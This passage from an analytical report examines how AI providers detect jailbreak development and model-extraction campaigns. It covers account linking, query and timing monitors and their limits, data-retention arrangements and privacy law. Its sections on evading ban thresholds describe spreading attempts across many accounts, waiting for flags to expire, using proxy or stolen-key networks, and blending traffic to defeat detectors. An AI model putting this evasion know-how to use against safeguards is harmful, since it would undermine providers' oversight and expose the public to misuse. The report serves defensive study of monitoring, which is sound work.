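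The ratio of 20 testers to each attacker is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. With equal numbers of each, half the list would be attackers. Some people also fit neither group, such as someone who pastes in a jailbreak from the internet to see what happens. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined public records of real chatbot conversations and found that the longest prompts were mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests and pasted text. Of 450 security and privacy prompts that the researchers read closely, 10.2% were questions about the model's abilities and limits, and 6.9% were harmful or offensive. The researchers took equal numbers from nine topics, so these figures aren't shares of all traffic, but they suggest that many people are curious about what a chatbot will do.

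The list is still useful. In the invented example, an account picked at random has a one in 100,000 chance of belonging to an attacker, while a flagged account has a chance of about one in 130, roughly 750 times higher. If each review took half an hour, three people could get through the list in a year. But automatically banning everyone on it would remove about 131 innocent users for each attacker.

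### What might tell attackers from testers

OpenAI has people review flagged conversations partly because automated systems can miss "intent or nuance". Reviewers should be good at clearing the novelist and the microbiologist, but they will find it much harder to clear the tester, whose conversations may contain nothing that distinguishes them from an attacker's.

A clue helps to the extent that it is more common among attackers than among testers. If 60% of attackers and 20% of testers sign up with a disposable email address, finding one would triple the odds that a flagged person is an attacker, raising the chance from 1 in 21 to 3 in 23, or about 13%. A second, unrelated clue of the same strength would raise it to 31%. A single clue would have to be 20 times as common among attackers as among testers to bring the chance to 50%.

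What users say about their purpose is unlikely to be very informative because, as Isak and Dressman point out, anyone can claim to be a student doing research for a class. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) notes that identical text cannot by itself reveal a difference in intent, and leaves open how much a user's history would add. When its researchers showed people an ambiguous request related to a cyberattack, 34.7% were inclined to refuse it and 42.1% were neutral or unsure.

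Experts also have trouble classifying requests. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups. They had to discuss the borderline cases because the answer often depended on missing details, including whether the person making the request had permission.

The range of topics an account asks about might help a little in telling researchers from attackers. A researcher measuring a model's safeguards may work through a standard list of forbidden topics, while someone who wants to make a particular poison has little reason to ask about bombs. But a criminal who plans to sell a universal jailbreak also needs to test it on many topics, and a researcher may specialize in one.

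A user's behavior after a jailbreak works is probably more revealing. A tester may record the success and move on, while an attacker is more likely to keep asking practical questions, such as how to replace an ingredient or why a step failed. But some testers also have to press for detail. Anthropic's bounty program, for example, judged attacks partly by how detailed the answers were.

This evidence also tends to arrive late, after the model has started giving harmful answers. Pramod and colleagues studied how well monitors timed their alarms when a user had split a harmful task into parts. They counted an alarm as timely if it came between the AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. All 17 monitor versions they tried did poorly.

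Concealment is another possible sign. Attackers may use disposable addresses, hide their location or spread their work over several accounts, which a provider may be able to link. But a researcher who expects a ban has good reason to do the same, so concealment is weaker evidence of an attack when a provider bans testers readily.

The strongest clues usually come from outside the service. In one 2025 case, OpenAI found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. An honest tester is very unlikely to have a record like that, but an attacker who is just starting out doesn't have one either.

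A provider can also ask a user to explain suspicious activity. Microsoft lets customers do this, so a tester can name an employer, describe the project or show permission for the work. The provider has to check the explanation because an attacker can invent one, and an independent researcher may have little evidence to offer. Approved-access programs make these checks before testing begins.

Reporting a finished jailbreak to the provider may be the clearest sign of good faith, since few attackers would give away a working attack. But the report comes only at the end of the work, so a provider that closes accounts early may never receive it.

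## How separate accounts are linked, and where linking fails

A rule that bans an account after a set number of flags gives attackers a reason to use many accounts at once. In the hypothetical attack that raises 10,000 flags on a service that bans after 20, an attacker who uses one account at a time would have 500 accounts banned, while one who opens 527 accounts at the start and stops using each after 19 flags would have none banned.

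The provider can catch this second attacker only by working out that the 527 accounts belong together and adding up their flags. This cross-account monitoring creates a new way to punish innocent people. Suppose ten students in a university lab are testing a model and each has five flags. None of them is close to a ban, but a provider that treats the lab as one user will count 50 flags and may close all ten accounts.

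### Payment, network and device data

Providers first try to link accounts through information other than what users write, such as how a customer pays, which internet (IP) address each request comes from, and some details of the device or software that sent it. Two accounts paid for with the same card probably belong to the same person or organization. A shared IP address is weaker evidence, because everyone in an office or a dormitory may have the same one.

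The best-known case involves model extraction. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

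Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through their shared payment methods and the identical patterns of traffic they sent at coordinated times. It used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt, to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and found metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their services. Moonshot was harder to detect because it used several types of account and routes to the model.

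The prompts also helped link the accounts. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. Any customer might send a prompt like that, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic has described this evidence but not published it. The three companies had not responded to the accusation when TechInformed covered it. CyberScoop reported that in September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, also accused Chinese AI companies of extracting American models' abilities on an industrial scale.

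The three companies got much of their access through commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Linking two accounts to a network like this shows that they share a reseller, but not that the same person writes their prompts.

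Networks of this size would also defeat a ban threshold for jailbreaks. If someone spread the 198,000 attempts from Anthropic's classifier test over 24,000 accounts, each account would send about eight. Even if one attempt in twenty were flagged, most accounts would never be flagged. The jailbreak developer wouldn't have to build the network, since these services are already for sale.

Later cases suggest that a provider can find a network and still struggle to stop it. Anthropic says that Alibaba, another Chinese company, used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that disguised their locations and payment details. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Other networks use stolen API keys, so the payment data leads to the victim of the theft.

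One of Anthropic's cases resembles jailbreak development. A lab sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The trial and error was visible in Anthropic's records, but Anthropic evidently did not stop the lab before it found techniques that worked.

Anthropic now tries to trace a network to an organization and act against all of its accounts together. It also requires some suspicious users to prove their identity. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that the three companies share information about extraction through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This sharing may help when an attacker divides the work among providers.

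Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because fraudsters most often exploited those routes, so some of the burden falls on researchers. A provider that makes access easier for researchers therefore has to expect attackers to apply too.

By October, Anthropic had early evidence that its newer methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). This reduction can't be attributed to account linking alone, because Anthropic also limited access to Claude's reasoning and used classifiers to block attempts to extract it, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement.

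The same report says that Anthropic has resumed charging for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%. This usefully complements linking, because attackers are charged for each failed attempt even if they spread the attempts over more accounts. Attackers using stolen cards would still avoid paying, and honest testers would be charged too.

### When only the questions are left

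If an attacker has hidden every shared card, address and device, the provider can still compare what the accounts ask. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) studied how much this comparison can reveal. Khilar considered a provider that monitors many accounts for a week without knowing whether an attacker controls some of them. Each of the attacker's accounts sends about as many questions as a typical user, so none stands out by volume. The provider wants an alarm that goes off in no more than 1% of weeks without an attack and names a short list of accounts to review.

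For ordinary traffic, Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymized IP address as an account. Khilar designed the monitor using about a million user messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used in designing it. In the main experiments, 50 simulated attacker accounts replaced ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 questions a week, or about 33 each.

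The monitor works as follows:

1. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics. Software combines these into a topic fingerprint for each account.
2. The software adjusts each fingerprint for the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic, so that asking about a popular topic doesn't make an account look unusual.
3. It searches for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way.
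4. It scores the group by comparing how concentrated its questions are on a broad topic with how many are near-duplicates.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of the scores from past weeks.

Suppose a group's questions are 20 times as concentrated on a broad topic as chance would predict, but only twice as concentrated at the level of near-duplicates. The ratio is 10, which is high. If students all paste in the same homework problem, the figures might be 20 and 15, a ratio of only 1.3. Khilar's score is the logarithm of this ratio, which ranks the groups in the same order.

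Step 5 uses whole past weeks because ordinary users also act in groups. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's software may send similar prompts from several accounts. In any given week, an attack is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group, a limit that Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier.

### A limit that no better detector can remove

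Sometimes a harmless group may behave exactly as the attacker's accounts would. Let p be the probability that such a group appears in a week without an attack, and let a be the highest false-alarm rate the provider will accept. Khilar proves that, if the group's behavior is independent of the rest of the week's traffic,

chance of detecting the attack ≤ a / p

If a test can't tell the two groups apart and detects the attack with probability d, it also goes off with probability d when the harmless group appears. Harmless groups alone therefore cause false alarms in a fraction p × d of weeks. This fraction can't be more than a, so d can't be more than a/p.

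Suppose a matching harmless group appears in one week out of 20, so p is 5%, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. The test can then detect at most 20% of attacks. A test that caught 60% would also go off in 60% of the weeks with the harmless group, causing false alarms in 3% of all weeks.

This makes jailbreak development hard to monitor if teams of safety testers are always at work. If every week some team did exactly what an attacker's accounts do, p would be 1, and the test could catch only 1% of attacks. As with single accounts, only information from outside the messages would help.

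Attack traffic that exactly matches ordinary use may be rare, but relays could come close. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. The requests came from Moonshot's real customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Khilar considers relays the hardest case for a monitor that reads only questions, though the study did not simulate a relay. A relay that mixed several people's conversations in one account might still look odd.

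### What the monitor caught

Khilar tested several versions of the monitor. The original was easily distracted by individual users with one strong interest. A later version, called hollowed selection, ignores how unusual each account is and considers only whether the accounts differ from normal in the same direction. These are the results for the 17 untouched weeks:

| Activity added to ordinary traffic | Original: weeks with an alarm | Hollowed selection: weeks with an alarm |
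|---|---|---|
| Extraction with questions from a math dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same, with half the questions replaced by ordinary ones | 0% | 57% |
| Extraction using only questions that real users had asked | 0% | 0–4% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% |

A third version caught the simple math campaigns in 97% of weeks, so the range across versions was 86 to 100%. The false alarm rate was nearly twice the intended 1%. Comparing accounts was much more effective than judging each one separately, which had caught 1% or less of these campaigns in the earlier weeks.

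It also did better than the existing method in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), which compares a whole window of mixed traffic with normal traffic without first picking out a group. In Khilar's earlier weeks, that method caught 60% of the math campaigns but had a false alarm rate of 11.6%.

Evading the monitor made the collected answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would collect, then tested it on school math problems. The ordinary extraction campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. This result comes from one small model and one test. Models that already had the skill, however, learned just as much from disguised campaigns as from ordinary ones.

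The results were much worse when attackers were rare. Khilar found no usable detector when the attacker controlled 2.5% or less of the accounts. In the main tests, the attacker controlled 14% to 50%. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attacker accounts would be 0.05%.

With 50 attacker accounts among 10,000, the original version never caught the campaign because it didn't select the right accounts. Those accounts would have scored high enough to set off the alarm if the software had selected them as its group. A version that examined up to 20 groups found them again, but only with a threshold chosen in hindsight. With thresholds that a provider could have set in advance, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%.

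An alarm also reveals only part of a campaign. In the earlier weeks, 94 to 100% of the accounts that the original version flagged belonged to the attacker, but they made up only 12 to 31% of the attacker's accounts. Even if the provider banned them all, most of the campaign could continue. Because the monitor's baseline for normal traffic comes from recent weeks, an attack that grows slowly can also become part of that baseline. Hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32% against such an attack.

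Comparing questions is more useful when the provider already knows some of the attacker's accounts. Given 30% of them, Khilar's software found 96 to 100% by adding the accounts most similar to the known ones. This again relied on thresholds chosen in hindsight, and the software was given the size of the campaign. Still, the result suggests that a provider could sensibly use a shared card or address to find a few accounts, then compare questions to find the rest.

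### Why evaluators set off the alarm

Khilar simulated harmless groups that used 3 or 10 accounts to run GSM8K, a benchmark that measures models with a standard set of school math problems. These groups set off the original version of the detector in 79 to 80% of the earlier weeks, about as often as extraction did.

The 80% figure means that the monitor will probably flag an evaluator who runs benchmarks from several accounts, and that its score won't distinguish the evaluator from a company copying the model. It isn't the share of alarms caused by benchmark runs, which would depend on how many people run benchmarks this way and how many attackers there are.

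The monitor was detecting any group that concentrated on a topic ordinary users seldom raise, as a benchmark run does. It was supposed to recognize extraction by its varied, machine-made questions. Khilar tested this idea and rejected it, because questions written by people set off the alarm more often than generated ones, at 94% against 79%.

Evaluators may have innocent reasons to use several accounts. Each member of a team may have one, or the team may need to send more requests than one account allows. If they use a single account instead, they look less like a coordinated group, but all their flags accumulate on that account.

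Broad tests set off the alarm much less often. MMLU, a benchmark that covers dozens of subjects, did so in only 2 to 7% of weeks. Safety evaluations often can't be so broad, because a team that wants to know whether a model will help make biological weapons has to ask a lot of questions about biology. Many of those questions may also set off content classifiers, so the team could look suspicious both for its narrow focus and for the content of its questions.

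Khilar recommends that people review every alarm and expect to find evaluators among them. A reviewer who knew about a benchmark run in advance could clear it quickly, but evaluators would have to be willing to identify themselves. A provider that banned accounts automatically would risk removing the people who measure its model most systematically.

### How much carries over to jailbreaks

All of Khilar's attackers were extracting a model, so they sent innocent questions and wanted ordinary answers. Khilar's monitor doesn't use the refusals and blocked requests that reveal jailbreak development. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with similar refusals might do considerably better, but Khilar did not test one.

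Near-identical retries could make jailbreaks harder for this monitor to detect, because near-duplicates lower a group's score. The effect may be small, since adding exact repeats to an extraction campaign reduced detection only from 79% to 73%.

Time is probably a bigger problem. Extraction campaigns can last for months, so a provider can combine evidence from several weeks. If D measures how much an attack changes the distribution of the weekly scores, the best possible test needs on average about

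ln(1/a) / D weeks

With a at 1%, the numerator is 4.6. Detection takes about five weeks if D is 1, and about 18 weeks if the attacker blends in well enough to reduce D to 0.25. These values of D are invented, but AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours. A monitor that checks once a week would probably have found it too late, if at all.

WildChat contains consumer conversations, but much attack traffic goes through an API, where customers' scripts may produce more harmless coordination. An IP address is only a rough substitute for an account, since several people may share an address and one person may use several. Khilar invented the campaigns and inserted them into this traffic, so the results don't show how often the monitor would catch real attackers. Khilar did publish all 184 predictions made before the experiments, including the 74 that failed.

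### Faster clues from timing

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a November follow-up, links accounts using only the times when requests start and finish. When a program spreads work over many accounts, the accounts tend to take turns. If eight copies of the program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for one answer before sending the next request, at most eight accounts are busy at a time, and the number of busy accounts stays unusually steady. Among the accounts of 40 unrelated people, that number would vary more.

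One of the paper's measures is the variance of the total number of requests in progress, divided by the sum of each account's variance. Suppose two accounts are each busy half the time, so each has a variance of 0.25. If they are unrelated, the variance of their total is 0.5 and the ratio is 1. If they take strict turns, exactly one is always busy, so the total never varies and the ratio is 0.

When 20% of a campaign's accounts were already known, ranking the other accounts by timing placed most of the campaign's remaining accounts above unrelated ones within 20 minutes. The AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for several ways of distributing the work, in both a test system and traffic from a real AI service. That would be fast enough to interrupt many jailbreak searches. But the provider has to identify the first accounts some other way, because searching the real traffic without any known accounts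 failed to find the simulated campaigns. Some ways of dividing the work also leave no pattern in the timing, though they can slow the attacker down.

A legitimate company that spreads its work over several API keys produces the same timing pattern as an attack campaign. Khilar notes that timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they share it.

A provider could also test a suspicious group by slowing its accounts at random times and watching whether other accounts take over the work. In simulations for the October paper, Khilar found that this test exposed every campaign that shifted its work to accounts the provider had not yet flagged. However, in 82 to 98% of runs, it also raised a false alarm about a harmless team that used backup accounts. The test took 12 weeks, during which the provider would slow any honest customers it had wrongly included.

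## Storing conversations for monitoring, and who may read them

A provider can count an account's failed jailbreak attempts only if it keeps some record of them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), software that sees only the text of the current request can't tell a user's hundredth attempt from the first.

How much data a provider has to keep depends on what it wants to do. Counting flags requires only an account number, a time and a severity score. Spotting reworded copies of a refused prompt requires at least a numerical fingerprint of each prompt, which can reveal a good deal about the text. Checking whether a flag was a mistake, or searching last month's traffic for a technique discovered today, requires the text itself. Zero data retention (ZDR) therefore allows a provider to count flags but rules out most of the investigation that would normally follow a flag.

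### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards and is for approved partners. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Businesses with zero-data-retention agreements had to turn retention on or stay with older models. The rule now also applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

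Besides best-of-N jailbreaking, Anthropic gave state espionage and data extortion as reasons for storing conversations. It later added stolen credentials, because spotting a thief who uses a company's API key may require comparing the thief's requests with the company's normal traffic. When the US government's order forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said the storage rule allowed it to "research and mitigate jailbreaks" but admitted the rule carried "real costs for us with customers".

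Along with the rule, Anthropic promised in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that its employees could open a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that blocked copying and export, and a log they couldn't alter would record each access. Anthropic also said it would not use the data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety, as The Free Press Journal reported.

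Anthropic has since loosened the wording. It still promises approved reviewers and a log, but a flag for "potential harm" is now just one example of when staff may read a conversation. It has dropped the word "serious" from that phrase, along with the sentence about blocking copies. In June, it said it would keep text beyond 30 days only for a safety investigation or a legal duty, but now a flag from its automated systems is enough. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. People who test jailbreaks set off a lot of flags, so these changes probably affect them more than most customers.

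Keeping records for only 30 days also helps patient attackers. The hypothetical attack raises 10,000 flags on a service that bans an account after 20. If flags expire after 30 days, an attacker with 50 accounts can collect 19 flags on each, wait for them to expire and start again. The attack would take about ten months and never cause a ban. If flags never expired, the attacker would need 527 accounts. A provider could prevent this by keeping the flags for longer than the text, which would intrude much less on privacy than keeping everything.

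### Why businesses objected

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention rule, according to a Verge story relayed by Reuters and PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Employees could not use the model in Microsoft's internal version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but could still use other Claude models. Microsoft offered Fable 5 to business customers of its own Copilot software, but their administrators had to opt in, and Microsoft warned them that the model provider would control the stored data.

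Many businesses have made promises to their clients about who will hold the clients' information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that adding another "trusted data vendor" can require a business to notify all its customers and update contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may see certain records, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports.

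Courts can also demand stored records. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, after the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had no records of theirs to keep. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the consultancy Forrester called safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" adjacent concepts.

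Anthropic also lost an independent test of Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Retention can therefore deter evaluators even if nobody mistakes them for attackers.

### Leaving the records with the customer

OpenAI offered an alternative in August with a preview of Private Safety Processing, which it described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It works as follows:

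1. The customer's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. Software looks for patterns across related requests, such as repeated probing of safeguards.
3. If it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act. A customer who disagrees can choose to share the text in an appeal.

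OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for staff to review because US law requires it to report such material.

The last step protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI could penalize a customer based on a label, and the customer might have to reveal confidential text to show that the label was wrong.

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers, and opened the public beta in late November. EFS keeps the records in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of them, and any flags go to the customer's security staff. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each alert, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses. Customers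 choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the encryption keys, and whether to exclude Anthropic's reviewers.

EFS is not quite zero retention. Before the launch, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that a required copy would still exist, wherever the customer kept it. An attacker who broke into the customer's cloud might find it.

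Some customers buy Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access through a service called Bedrock. At the June launch, Bedrock customers had to permit AWS to share their data with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS no longer shares this data, and its own staff carry out any human review.

The main arrangements compare like this:

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who runs detection | Who reads flagged text | What the AI provider can compare across customers |
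|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | Nobody, after the reply | The provider, one request at a time | Nobody | Signals about single requests |
| 30-day rule, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The text itself |
| 30-day rule, through Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS staff | No text |
| EFS, bought from Anthropic | The customer | Anthropic's software | The customer's staff | Unclear |
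| EFS, through Amazon Bedrock or Google | The customer | The cloud company | The customer's staff | Unclear |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | OpenAI's software | The customer's staff | Categories and severities of alerts |

The two newer designs keep the provider's employees from reading the text, but its software still has to decrypt the text to scan it. Neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit when it announced its design. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers OpenAI's system entirely feasible but hard to verify.

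While EFS rolls out, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal business. On Bedrock, this arrangement lasts until December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For these customers, Anthropic temporarily lacks the history it said it needed. It presumably considers them low-risk, and it can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

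### When an attack involves several customers, or the customer is the attacker

When customers hold the records, an attack spread over several companies is harder to detect. Suppose an attacker has stolen API keys from 50 companies and sends 200 jailbreak attempts through each. If one attempt in twenty raises a flag, each company's records contain ten flags, which is below a threshold of 20, but a provider that held all the records could find 500.

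Under its design, OpenAI could compare alerts from different customers, but ten flags might not produce an alert. Even if they did, the alerts' categories and severities would be weak evidence of a connection, because when a new jailbreak appears online, unrelated people at many companies may try it on the same day. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, but it did not specify in its announcement whether the "related interactions" it analyzes can belong to different customers.

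A provider could still link customers without reading their prompts. Khilar's timing method, for example, doesn't need stored text. Comparing what people ask is harder, because the provider would have to collect fingerprints of prompts from many customers' storage. Some customers would probably object to that too.

An alert sent to the customer is useless if the customer is the attacker. A criminal who had set up a company could ignore every Safety Case. OpenAI would at least receive the category and severity and could close the account. Anthropic says that EFS flags go directly to the customer, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic also receives a copy. The classifiers that check each request would still run, though a finished jailbreak is designed to get past them.

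Customers are better placed than the provider to catch a thief or a rogue employee. A bank's security team knows who works there, which projects need hacking tools and whether an employee was on vacation when the requests arrived, while an outside reviewer would have to guess. But the customer's staff have to read the alerts, so a company without a capable security team may gain very little from them.

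These arrangements probably only slightly reduce the provider's ability to catch jailbreak developers, as long as eligibility stays strict. A large bank is much more likely to have its key stolen than to build a universal jailbreak. The risk grows if eligibility widens. Anthropic already lets some products built on Claude offer ZDR to their own business customers, and it may know much less about those companies.

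### Ways to reduce human reading

Anthropic's Clio is a system for studying how people use Claude without having employees read users' conversations. An AI model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio then removes groups that are too small and checks that the remaining descriptions don't identify anyone. Anthropic says employees cannot access the raw conversations through Clio.

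In a test Anthropic published in 2024, Clio recovered the known topics of about 20,000 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to show what people commonly use Claude for, but the test didn't measure how well Clio finds attackers. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are about building a jailbreak. If Clio puts 6% of all conversations under the wrong topic, and the mistakes are spread evenly over 1,000 topics, the jailbreak topic will contain about 60 unrelated conversations and 94 correct ones.

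The minimum group size that protects individual users also hides a lone attacker. Clio is better suited to finding campaigns. In 2024, Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. But to ban such a network, a provider has to trace the pattern back to particular accounts, which removes some of the privacy that grouping provides.

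When a person has to read a conversation, the provider can hide parts of it. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small open model that finds names, addresses, phone numbers, passwords and other private details so software can mask them. A reviewer can usually judge a jailbreak attempt without knowing the names in it. Masking won't protect a company whose secret is the text itself, such as its source code or an unpublished set of test questions.

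A provider can also store less. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the requests and answers that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, but for Fable 5 it keeps all requests and answers. At the flag rate Anthropic measured on real traffic, a provider that stored only flagged requests would keep about 500 of every million harmless requests a business sends.

Storing only flagged conversations works unusually well for detecting attack development, because so many of the failed attempts are flagged. It works less well against espionage or a harmful task split into innocent questions, and it would lose any successful jailbreak that the classifier missed. If the main purpose is to catch people developing jailbreaks, storing only flagged conversations seems a better starting point than storing everything.

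### What privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for handling personal data. For monitoring, the most likely basis is "legitimate interests". The company must have a genuine interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, so protecting a model's safeguards should qualify.

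It is harder to show that storing conversations is necessary. The GDPR's data minimization principle limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose, and a related rule limits how long it may keep that data. So a provider that stores every conversation should be able to explain why storing only the flagged ones isn't enough. Anthropic can point to espionage campaigns made up of innocent-looking requests, but this argument is weaker for jailbreak development.

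The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. If losing an account counts as such an effect, a provider that removes human reviewers to protect privacy may still need a person to review a ban when the user contests it.

US law generally bans intercepting other people's communications but makes exceptions for the companies that carry them. The federal Wiretap Act lets a communications provider intercept messages when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". The Stored Communications Act lets a provider look at messages stored on its own service. It also lets the provider disclose them to protect its rights or property, or give them to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

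Congress wrote these exceptions with phone and email companies in mind, and it isn't settled how they apply to chatbots. A chatbot user is writing to the provider's own system, so the provider may count as a party to the conversation. The exception for protecting the provider's service fits jailbreaks fairly well, because a jailbreak attacks that service, but it fits less well when the aim is to protect the public from a weapon. Providers can also rely on the consent users give when they accept the terms.

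### Consumers have less say than businesses

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* makes the company responsible for deciding how it uses consumers' personal data. For business services, the customer has that responsibility, and Anthropic processes the data on the customer's behalf. A business therefore has to answer to its own clients for what Anthropic does, which gives it a reason to negotiate. The banks and other companies that negotiated got a new storage system, which they helped design.

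Consumers can only accept the standard terms or leave. OpenAI has never offered zero data retention on its consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train models on consumers' conversations and keep those conversations for five years unless users opted out of training, as The Stack reported. Even when users opt out, Anthropic has reserved the right to use flagged conversations to improve its detection of violations.

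Few independent researchers have a bank's bargaining power. Anthropic offers ZDR for Claude Code, its programming tool, only to qualified business accounts, and has to enable it itself. A researcher who tests Claude from a personal account therefore gives Anthropic a copy of every attempt, including unpublished attacks. Anthropic can use these copies to fix flaws sooner, but it can also block a technique before the researcher has finished measuring how well it works.

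## How banks, payment companies and security firms watch for preparation

Other criminals also have to prepare where a company can watch them. Someone who buys stolen card numbers has to find out which cards still work, a money launderer has to move funds through a bank, and a virus writer wants to know whether antivirus programs will detect the virus. Companies have looked for this kind of preparation for years, and some have published figures on how well they detect it.

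### Stolen cards and tiny purchases

*Protect yourself from card testing*, a guide by Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, explains how thieves check stolen cards. A script tries each card by making a tiny payment or by saving the card on a shop's website without buying anything. Saving a card is safer for the thief because it usually doesn't appear on the owner's statement. The thief then buys things with the cards that work or sells them. Visa (2024) put the resulting fraud at $1.1 billion a year.

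Failed attempts reveal card testers, just as they reveal people developing jailbreaks. Most stolen cards no longer work, so a shop under attack sees a jump in declined payments, often for tiny amounts and under nonsensical names. J.P. Morgan's *What is card testing?* recommends limiting how many attempts can come from one email, billing or IP address, recognizing returning devices, and checking the card's security code. Stripe warns that a single rule, such as blocking an IP address, is usually not enough.

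Stripe also suggests making further attempts harder instead of banning anyone. The first payment from an IP address might go through normally, while later ones in the next few hours require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated scripts. An honest shopper would hardly notice, but a script testing 10,000 cards from one address would face a CAPTCHA on nearly every attempt.

Companies have little time to act. Visa found that a third of the tested cards later used for fraud had their first fraudulent charge within five days of the successful test. During a wave of attacks in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million tests a day at the peak, and its engineers cut the time needed to launch an improved detector from a day or two to an hour. Stripe says it halved the number of successful attacks that year without blocking a larger share of honest payments.

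In 2025, Stripe introduced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe's detection rate for attacks on large businesses rose from 59% to 97%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. No AI provider has published comparable figures for detecting people who are developing jailbreaks.

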